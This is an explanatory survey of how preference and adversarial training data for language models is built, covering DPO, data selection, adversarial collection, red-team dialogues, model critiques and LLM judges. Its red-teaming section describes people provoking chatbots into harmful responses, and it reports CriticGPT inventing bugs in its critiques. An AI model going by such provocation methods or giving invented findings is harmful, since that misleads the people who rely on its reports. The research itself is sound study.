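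A toy calculation shows why. Give each word two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis: No = (−1, 0), Never = (−1.5, 1), Yes = (1, 0). A training step moves the model's internal state in the direction No − Never = (0.5, −1). Each word's score then changes by its inner product with that direction, which is −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". If the model started at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", one step would raise "Yes" to 13%, and five would raise it to about 90%. This happens because the two negative words are so similar that subtracting one from the other leaves a direction pointing towards "Yes".

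The same effect, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement, appeared in a more realistic test. They used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the responsible pairs, they computed

CHES = ⟨h_c, h_r⟩ − ‖h_c‖²

where h_c and h_r are the sums of the model's internal representations over the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the collapse, and did so better than adding an imitation term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) later reported that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses also fall on held-out test data.

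The coverage theorem is correct that the pairs contain no judgment of unseen responses, but its conclusion about the probabilities of those responses doesn't hold in a real network. Because responses share parameters, training on the pairs changes those probabilities too, and whether it improves them depends on how the model represents the responses. Developers wouldn't want to remove this sharing, because useful generalization also depends on it.

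### Chosen against rejected quality

For their experiments, Pan and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts with responses from several models. A 27-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series scored the responses, and they kept five per prompt, from best to worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent and a statistical correction reduces the advantage of long answers. Each figure averages three runs:

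| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response raised the UltraFeedback score by 10.7 points. Changing the rejected response while keeping the best chosen one changed the score by at most 2.9 points, though on UltraFeedback the score rose steadily as the rejected responses got worse. Scores on other benchmarks changed less. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, raising the chosen response from the lowest to the highest quality added about one point on both datasets. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, every model trained on Open Assistant 2 did worse than the starting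 model.

A larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses often comes with a higher-quality chosen response, so the researchers used UltraFeedback to separate the two effects. When the gaps were large and nearly equal in size, improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 33.0. When the gaps were small, it raised the score from 21.3 to 28.4. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised the score by 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. This is fairly strong evidence about AlpacaEval, although "quality" here means the score from one reward model.

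They also mixed in on-policy rejected responses, sampled from the model itself. Off-policy responses, which come from other models or from people, may include mistakes that this model would never make. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share of on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2. With low-quality chosen responses, the score rose less, from 25.8 to 27.7 with a 10% share and 27.4 with a 20% share. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by about two points in the high-quality case. According to Song's survey, developers who can't sample new responses can instead give less weight to responses that the current policy would be unlikely to produce.

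If the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are sampled from the current policy, DPO becomes close to supervised fine-tuning. At small β, every pair gets a weight of about one half, so each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of a sample from the policy. But the gradient of log π, averaged over the policy's own samples, is zero, so the decreases cancel on average. This leaves imitation of the chosen responses, plus a small KL penalty. The experiments agree reasonably well with this analysis. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses scored 35.8.

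### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a quality ceiling. Its first experiment used a deliberately silly goal, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 5.9 on average, and fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word made a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed the original average. The model had learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, and it went far beyond the numbers in them.

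The approach also worked for general ability. Starting from the same Tülu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used, Geng and colleagues took all the chosen responses from a 3B Qwen model and all the rejected ones from a 1.5B Qwen model, without judging individual pairs. The trained model matched the official Tülu 3 model across 11 benchmarks, even though the official model's preference data relied on much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings. They found that the chosen responses must not be significantly worse than the starting model's own. Above that threshold, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

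This contradicts the claim that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, but perhaps less than it seems. The results may disagree partly because the measures differ: the large effects of chosen quality were on AlpacaEval, while the delta results average many kinds of test. Some of the low-quality chosen responses may also have been below the threshold. Even the weakest UltraFeedback combination, low over worst, doubled the starting model's AlpacaEval score. A developer with access to excellent responses should probably use them, but preference training can still work without them.

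### Selecting by margin, uncertainty or variance

If labels are expensive, a developer will want to label only the most useful comparisons. Song distinguishes two common criteria for selecting them. Margin-based selection keeps pairs in which one response is clearly better, according to either explicit scores or the policy's own probabilities. Uncertainty-based selection picks cases where the policy has low confidence, using measures such as entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The two criteria can conflict, because a pair with a wide margin gives a reliable label but may contain nothing the policy hasn't already learned.

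Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a criterion for choosing prompts. Sample several responses from the model, score them with a reward model, and convert each pair of scores into a preference probability p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j). The preference variance is

PVar(x) = average over all pairs of (p_ij − ½)²

The variance of the scores for a prompt's responses ranges from 0, when all responses score the same, to almost 0.25. "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because nearly every answer is a version of yes. "How to hack a computer?" has a high variance because some responses comply and others refuse.

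The variance of the preference probabilities across response pairs captures more information than the largest margin between scores. If five responses score 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, the variance is about 0.17. If four score 6 and one scores 0, the largest margin is the same, but the variance is only 0.10 because most pairs are ties.

The theoretical argument is an upper limit on the size of the training update for a prompt:

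‖gradient‖ ≤ C · PVar^(1/3)

If every pair is a toss-up, the two possible labels push the model in opposite directions about equally often and mostly cancel. The proof divides pairs into those with p within a distance c of ½, which contribute at most an amount proportional to c, and the rest, whose share can't exceed PVar/c². Choosing c to minimize the total gives the cube root. The inequality shows that a model can't learn much from a low-variance prompt, but not that it learns a lot from a high-variance one, or that what it learns is good.

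Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. With prompts from UltraFeedback and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, training on the highest-variance half gave AlpacaEval scores 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half. Selecting by variance also beat selecting by largest margin in all six comparisons on two other datasets, by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

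Their most striking result used UltraFeedback's original labels. Training Llama on the top 10% of prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set and 24.8% before DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the figures were 30.3%, 28.8% and 21.3%. But the experiment didn't include a random 10% for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from selecting by variance. Both models went through their data twice, so the full-set model got ten times as much training, and perhaps a smaller amount of any data would have worked nearly as well. Guo and colleagues also describe the labels as human, but Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) say in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that they are based on GPT-4. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show how much human work the method would save.

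### Active selection against random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included a random baseline with the same number of labels. It studied online DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses throughout training and a judge labels some of the pairs. The active method first picked the prompts with the highest entropy, then chose the pairs from these with the widest margin according to the policy's own implied rewards.

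The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, and the judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve the win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, random selection lowered its scores on ordinary capability benchmarks by an average of 12 points. The drop varied hugely between runs because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the drop was 0.4 points. This kind of damage didn't show up in win rates, since policies trained under DeBERTa often won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

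Selection by variance seemed to work where this method didn't, and one reason could be the source of the scores. Guo and colleagues used an external reward model, but the active method took its margins from the policy, where a wide margin means that the policy already separates the pair. If the judge ranks the pair the same way, DPO gives it little weight.

The candidate pools also differed. Guo and colleagues filtered a fixed pool once, before training, whereas in online DPO even random pairs consist of fresh responses that suit the current policy, so selection has less to improve. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) fits this explanation, since it reports gains over other selection methods when choosing pairs from a fixed pool, though for training a reward model.

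Or the benefit may be small. Results varied so much between Oh and colleagues' runs that an advantage of one or two points over random choice would be easy to miss. They tested only one active method, so a variance filter in online DPO is an obvious next experiment.

### Rebuilding open preference datasets

Developers can also select from comparisons that already have labels. Djuhera and colleagues re-annotated five open datasets: TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 preference data), ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled each prompt's task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model scored both responses. In the first four datasets, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The other pairs aren't necessarily mislabelled, because the reward model makes mistakes and some responses are nearly identical. The labels and scores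 agreed more often for code pairs, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than a slightly worse explanation.

They then built a new dataset, UltraMix. The first version kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt, a difficulty above "very easy" and a higher score for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The chosen response also had to score above the 25th percentile of its dataset, or the 80th for Code-Preference-Pairs, to keep code from making up too much of the mix. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. A Llama model trained on them averaged 54.16 on 14 benchmarks, barely above the 53.96 it reached with the larger TuluDPO, but it did worse on code and on following instructions.

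The filters had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Djuhera and colleagues first added 17,000 maths and code pairs, which raised the average to 55.36. Adding 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, whose prompts were only average but whose chosen responses scored highly, then raised it to 56.04, a large gain from under 2% of the data. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and gave the best average on all eight models they tried.

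No single filter was enough to produce this result. It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks, because the researchers revised the recipe after seeing which benchmarks it scored poorly on, then tested it on the same benchmarks. UltraMix also combines five sources, so some of its advantage over TuluDPO may come from variety.

### Prompt quality and diversity

In most of the five datasets, chosen responses scored higher when the prompts were better written. More than 75% of the prompts in four of the datasets were good or excellent, but 35% of HelpSteer's were average or worse, often because they lacked context or left the user's intention unclear. The correlation doesn't prove that poor prompts harm training, since a clear question may be easier to answer well. Adding average prompts in the last step of UltraMix helped, which is a reason not to filter too strictly.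 Real users also write vague requests, which a dataset of polished prompts wouldn't cover.

According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), crowdworkers produced the helpful part of Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset by asking a model for advice or assistance. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses, with no explicit guidelines on what counted as harm. These prompts therefore reflect whatever harms occurred to those workers, and the dataset has no comparisons for dangerous kinds of request that none of them tried. Some of their attempts may also have been poor tests, because if a prompt provokes nothing harmful, the label only ranks two harmless responses.

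The workers also had to pick the more harmful response, considering only harm. An answer that ignored the question could therefore rank above a useful one that carried a slight risk.

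## Collecting data while people work with a live model

The crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful responses for Anthropic's dataset talked to a live model, so they could see each reply and adjust their next message. This method, called human-and-model-in-the-loop collection, gathers data in rounds in which people and a live model respond to each other. It is useful because people look for the model's mistakes directly, whereas a fixed set of prompts may miss most of them. Researchers first developed the method on tasks with right and wrong answers, where it is easier to tell whether the data helps.

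### The loop in Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) named the procedure in *Adversarial NLI*. Their task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Models already scored around 90% on the standard datasets, but partly because they relied on accidental patterns in how annotators wrote.

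An annotator received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The model's prediction appeared at once. If the model was right, the annotator tried again, up to five times in the first round and up to ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected data and started another round with new passages. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The annotator wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

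Three rounds produced 162,865 training examples. In the first round, 18.3% of the hypotheses were verified model errors. The figure fell to 8.1% in the second round and was 8.6% in the third, which added harder material such as court transcripts. On the third round's Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

Nie and colleagues tested the data's value by replacing half of an ordinary training set with adversarial examples, keeping the total size the same. Accuracy on third-round adversarial examples rose from 27.1% to 42.0%, while accuracy on SNLI, a standard dataset, barely changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3%.

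The examples also depend on which model people were trying to fool. RoBERTa, the model used in the second round, got only 19.3% of that round's test examples right, while BERT, an older and usually weaker model, got 32.6%. Guessing would be expected to get 33%. Nie and colleagues had tried to reduce this dependence by switching at random between several copies of RoBERTa, but the copies evidently shared many weaknesses.

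### Dynabench and the annotator's side

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the loop into a public web platform for NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The team mainly wanted tests that wouldn't become obsolete within a year. Creating and checking an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary NLI datasets. The team also worried that annotators might write unnatural text, or focus so much on the latest model's weaknesses that later models would forget what earlier ones had learned. Open-ended tasks were also a problem because there is no simple way to tell whether a model has been fooled.

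In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) described their experience using Dynabench. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 100 questions whose answers a model had to find in a passage. Dynabench recorded that they fooled the model 45 times, not counting two mistakes of their own. One person working alone took about 25 minutes for each success.

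They found another ten successes that the platform had missed, mainly because of how it scored answers. Dynabench compared the model's answer with the annotator's using

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the annotator's answer, and R is the share of the annotator's words that appear in the model's. Any score above 0.4 counted as correct. In one case, the right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" and the model gave "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". All four of its words match, so P = 1, and they make up four of the seven words in the right answer, so R = 4/7. The F1 is 0.73, and the model got credit for naming the wrong film.

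The annotators learned to exploit the model's bias toward short answers, for example by asking for the "full location" of a TV show's plot. They admitted that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably unhelpful for real use. A bonus for fooling the model rewards these tricks as much as finding serious gaps in the model's understanding.

### Trials of adversarial training data

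*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with a bonus for fooling the model BERT, with a bonus for fooling another model, ELECTRA, or with no model present. The study had 984 participants, including those who checked answers. The three groups used the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each passage they saw.

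The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions from the BERT and no-model groups. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second a random selection from the people trying to fool it, and the third ordinary questions. All three had the same number of questions per passage. After training on each set, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer this often:

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
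|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (also collected adversarially) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training data on nine of 12 datasets from outside the study. Adding the original 23,100 training questions to each training set narrowed the gap. Adversarial questions chosen at random typically gave better results than those that had fooled the model, so any benefit came more from people trying to fool the model than from their succeeding.

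A simple calculation shows how keeping only the successes can distort a dataset. If people write a share q_k of questions of type k, and the model gets a fraction e_k of them wrong, then the share of type k among the successes is

q_k · e_k / Σ_j q_j · e_j

Suppose half of all questions are about dates (the model gets 5% wrong), a tenth are about quantities (40% wrong), and the rest are mixed (15% wrong). Of the questions that fool the model, 20% are then about dates and 32% about quantities. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar shift in real data. They counted 148 questions beginning with "when" in a held-out set of 1,130 ordinary questions, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 among those that fooled BERT.

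Retraining the model between rounds changes its error rates. If the retrained model gets only 10% of quantities wrong, they drop to about 11% of the next round's successes. With a fixed model, they stay at 32% however many rounds people complete.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether many rounds would make a difference. They returned to NLI but used only ten passages, so that a model could improve quickly. Separate groups of annotators worked with no model, a fixed model or a model updated after every round. Over 20 rounds, each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, about 7,000 of which passed checking. The researchers then trained models on each set and tested them on 979 hypotheses that experts had written about the same passages without a model present.

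Ordinary data worked best in the first few rounds, but by round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on data from the updated loop reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, and the model trained on fixed-model data fell in between. Individual human annotators averaged 93.2%. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, so the loop makes financial sense only if ordinary data has stopped helping, which is roughly what happened here.

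The data from the updated loop was more varied and had fewer accidental clues. A model that saw only the hypothesis, without the passage, guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data. The advantage also held for ALBERT, a newer model not used in the collection. It scored 85.8% with the updated-loop data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 83.1% with the ordinary data.

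Wallace and colleagues thought the question-answering study had poor results because it used only a single round. That may be part of the reason, but the two studies also tested different things. The NLI models had roughly 700 training examples for each passage in the test, while the question-answering models were tested on datasets from other sources. When Wallace and colleagues tried other NLI datasets, all three kinds of data gave similar accuracy. So even after 20 rounds, the loop hadn't made the models better at unfamiliar material.

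*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) collected 2,000 questions from people trying to fool a model and 2,000 from people working without one, then tested on the same outside datasets as Kaushik and colleagues. This time the adversarial data did better, with an average F1 of 58.8 against 52.0. The model was much harder to fool, with verified errors on fewer than 2% of the questions. The bonus therefore encouraged people to write harder questions, though few of these fooled the model, which fits the earlier finding that effort matters more than success. Bartolo and colleagues also suspected that adversarial data helps most when there is little of it, but the 20-round study found the opposite.

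All these trials used models that pick a label or copy a phrase from a passage, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Still, the results give developers good reason to retrain the model often, keep the examples that failed to fool it, and mix in ordinary data, as Kiela and colleagues recommended.

### From trick questions to red-team dialogues

Researchers began applying this loop to safety with classifiers, which sort text into categories such as hateful and harmless. For Dynabench's hate speech task, trained analysts completed four rounds and produced 41,255 entries. For about half of their entries in the last three rounds, they also wrote a minimally changed version that reversed the correct label, to show the model the boundary between the labels. Kiela and colleagues reported that the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. Analysts needed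 training and continual feedback because whether a statement is hateful often depends on the speaker and the context.

In red teaming, people converse with a chatbot to search for harmful behaviour. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 red-teaming dialogues from Anthropic. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful response in each pair, and reversing these labels produces preference pairs for harmlessness. Among the models tested, larger models trained with RLHF were harder to provoke than smaller ones, while ordinary language models showed no such trend.

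The developers then use the new comparisons to update the reward model and the policy, and put the new policy in front of people to collect more. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this roughly once a week. Training the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's outputs helps keep its scores reliable as the policy changes.

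A red-team dialogue is harder to verify than an NLI example because two checkers can settle whether a sentence follows from a passage but may disagree about whether a response is harmful.

### Writing assistants

Writing questions that fool a strong model is slow, but a second model can speed it up. In the main experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, annotators could ask a "generative annotation assistant" to suggest a question, then use it, edit it or ignore it. The researchers collected 2,000 examples in each of 20 settings, varying the assistant's training data and how it chose its suggestions.

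In one setting, an assistant trained on earlier adversarial questions also suggested answers. The median time per example fell from 61.5 to 38.5 seconds, and the share of questions that fooled the target model rose from 1.9% to 5.6%. In another setting, the assistant offered only questions that the target model was likely to get wrong, which reduced the time per verified success from 81 minutes to 11.

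The effect on trained models was mixed. In the faster setting, F1 rose from 34.2 to 40.3 on questions written to fool BERT, but fell from 58.8 to 55.9 on the outside datasets. The assistant had learned from the same kind of question that appeared in the tests where it helped. Cheaper examples are therefore no bargain if the assistant steers everyone towards questions that real users wouldn't ask. (An annotator who accepts a suggestion unchanged is also closer to checking a model's work than to writing an example.)

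### Model-written critiques

Models can also help people judge responses. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write summaries focused on one aspect of a text, and to point out flaws in such summaries. Labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

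Labelers found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries when they had critiques to help them, and in 54% when they didn't. The critiques also lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But these figures alone don't show that the labelers became more accurate, because they could have accepted false criticisms of good summaries.

Saunders and colleagues therefore asked people to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques to be valid, against 73% for unassisted labelers. Assisted labelers also wrote more critiques. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Whether the help is worthwhile overall depends on how much damage invalid critiques do in training.

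Labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They may have been deferring to the critiques, or the critiques may have been good enough to use as written. The planted flaws are better evidence, because labelers detected more of them with help, even if they sometimes accepted too much.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) extended the approach to computer code with a model called CriticGPT, trained mostly on code with known bugs. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle errors and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the code and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts, which made this another adversarial loop. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward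 model and the critic itself. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could much more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded good.

Annotators preferred the models' critiques to human contractors' in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They still caught fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT, mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and didn't know some of the specialist libraries. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless.

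The drawback is that CriticGPT invents bugs. A longer critique tends to catch more real problems but also to include more imaginary ones and trivial complaints. To control this, the researchers generated many critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ · number of passages criticized

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and comments on two passages, while another scores 1.4 and comments on five. The first wins at λ = 0, but at λ = 0.3, which adds 0.3 points per passage, the second wins by 2.9 to 2.6. A developer can raise λ to reduce missed bugs or lower it to reduce false alarms.

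Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs. They often deleted the model's comments but rarely added their own, so their main contribution seems to have been filtering.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built DxHF, an interface that helps annotators compare two long responses without suggesting which is better. It breaks the responses into individual claims, highlights the ones most relevant to the conversation and links similar claims to show where the responses differ. In a study with 160 participants, it raised the accuracy of comparisons by an average of 5% but added 18 seconds to each one. It helped most when people were unsure. The gain is modest, but annotators can't simply copy an opinion from a list of claims. A bad decomposition could still hide an important difference, though.

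### Accuracy and deference

Help from a model can improve accuracy and make people defer to it at the same time. Suppose a model suggests one of two labels and is right with probability m. If a person follows right suggestions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the person's accuracy is

m · a + (1 − m) · (1 − b)

Suppose a person working alone gets 75% of cases right and a model gets 85% right. If the person accepts 95% of the model's correct answers (a = 0.95) and 70% of its wrong ones (b = 0.7), the person's accuracy rises to about 85%, but they correct only 30% of the model's mistakes. Working alone, they would have got 75% of those cases right, assuming their mistakes are independent of the model's. Average accuracy improves, but the human check loses most of its value in the cases where it matters. This is a serious loss for alignment data, because a reward model trained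 on the labels will learn the shared mistakes as if people had endorsed them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking factual claims in model outputs. An AI assistant improved their accuracy overall, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own label, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability. This supports the idea behind DxHF that help should make the material easier to judge without telling people what to conclude.

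Deference is harder to detect when there is no right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave model suggestions to crowdworkers labelling subjective material, in an experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident, and people adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Language models appeared to perform better when evaluated against the assisted labels than against labels from people working alone.

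Together, the studies support giving annotators model help that they can check, such as a specific bug report or a quotation from a source. On questions of taste or values, a suggested answer may replace the opinion the developer is paying for. A sensible precaution is to record the annotator's own answer before showing the model's, and to leave some items without help to measure the effect of the help.

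### Undeclared chatbot use

None of these precautions work if annotators consult a chatbot without saying so. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize research abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. They based the estimate on a classifier trained to recognize machine-written summaries and on keystroke records, which show whether someone typed or pasted a text.

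Such estimates depend heavily on the classifier's mistakes. If it flags a share f of the texts, catches a share t of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share w of the human ones, the true share is

(f − w) / (t − w)

Suppose a detector flags 40% of texts and catches 90% of the machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written texts is about 41% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of human texts, but only about 29% if it wrongly flags 20%. Keystrokes provide a useful second check, but they aren't conclusive either, since a person can paste text they wrote elsewhere or retype a chatbot's output. The 2023 study also covered only a few dozen summaries of one kind, so its range doesn't establish a rate for all annotation work.

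Later figures are nevertheless similar. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023) estimated the rate at about 30% for another summarization task when workers had no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of participants recruited from an online research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Self-reports don't depend on a classifier, but they may miss people who don't want to admit using a model.

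A buyer may not notice any drop in quality. The prevention study found that machine-assisted summaries were good but unusually alike, and that when workers were asked to avoid chatbots, their summaries left out more of the essential information. A developer who only wants competent demonstrations might even welcome the help if workers declared it. The harm is greater when the developer wants to learn how people differ. If ten annotators consult the same chatbot, their answers may agree closely, and the developer may mistake one model's output for a human consensus. When workers don't declare their use, the developer also can't record which model produced the data, which matters if hidden traits can pass between related models.

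These rates all concern written text, where there are words to classify and keystrokes to record. A preference label is a single click, so an annotator who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice leaves almost nothing to analyse. A developer could look for annotators whose choices match a popular chatbot's unusually often, but careful annotators would also match it on easy comparisons.

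## Labels written by models under human guidance

If annotators are likely to copy a chatbot's choices, a developer may as well ask the chatbot directly, because the developer then knows which model produced each label and can give that model written instructions. Song describes a broad shift from human annotators to LLM judges, which cost less and vary less in their judgments. People still write the instructions, and in some pipelines they also supply example labels or check the results.

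### From judge prompt to training label

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset this way. They had GPT-4 write 27,715 prompts covering 724 subjects, mostly from China's official catalogue of undergraduate programmes. Then 65 models answered every prompt. Judging all 2,080 possible pairs for each prompt would have been expensive, so the researchers sorted the responses into five clusters and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's answer. That left 10 pairs per prompt.

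The judge prompt contained two responses and instructions to score each for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. Scoring responses one at a time would have been cheaper, but when the models did this in early trials, they often gave subtly different responses the same score.

LLM judges also tend to favour a response because of its position. Suppose A deserves 7.5 and B deserves 7.8, but the judge adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. A wrongly wins 8.0 to 7.8 when it comes first, and B wins 8.3 to 7.5 when the order is reversed. Averaging the two runs gives A 7.75 and B 8.05, which restores the correct margin. Jin and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders for this reason. Averaging removes the bias completely only if the bonus is the same in both orders. Randomizing the order takes only one run, but B still loses whenever A comes first, so the systematic bias becomes label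 noise.

The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one, and the pair is used in reward model training or DPO as a human-labelled pair would be. Jin and colleagues used only GPT-4's labels for the final dataset. They ran DPO from ten starting models and compared their data with two other Chinese preference datasets, one of them labelled by people. Their data gave the best result on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, for all ten models when GPT-4o graded the answers and for eight when DeepSeek-V3 did. The human-labelled dataset had only 3,725 prompts, so this doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were better than people's.

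### Constitutional AI, RLAIF and UltraFeedback

The best-known early version of the method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, such as avoiding racism and respecting privacy, and the model applies them in two phases. It first criticizes and rewrites its own responses, and the rewrites become demonstrations. It then compares pairs of responses, and its choices become preference data.

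Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI also introduced the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which is now used for the whole approach. In a simpler, later version, an off-the-shelf model compares responses in place of an annotator. According to Song, another variant uses the policy itself as the judge, so the source of the labels changes during training.

UltraFeedback brought AI feedback to developers who couldn't afford to collect their own. Its prompts came from existing instruction datasets and its ratings from GPT-4. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared it with other public datasets by training a separate reward model on each. The UltraFeedback model averaged 68.8 across seven benchmarks, while models trained on two sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena averaged 62.5 and 61.7. But the UltraFeedback model scored only 64.4 on the benchmark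 that tests agreement with human votes, where the other two scored 67.1 and 69.4. That benchmark also comes from Chatbot Arena, which gave the models trained on human votes an advantage. Models or automatic checks supplied many of the labels in the other six benchmarks, which may favour UltraFeedback.

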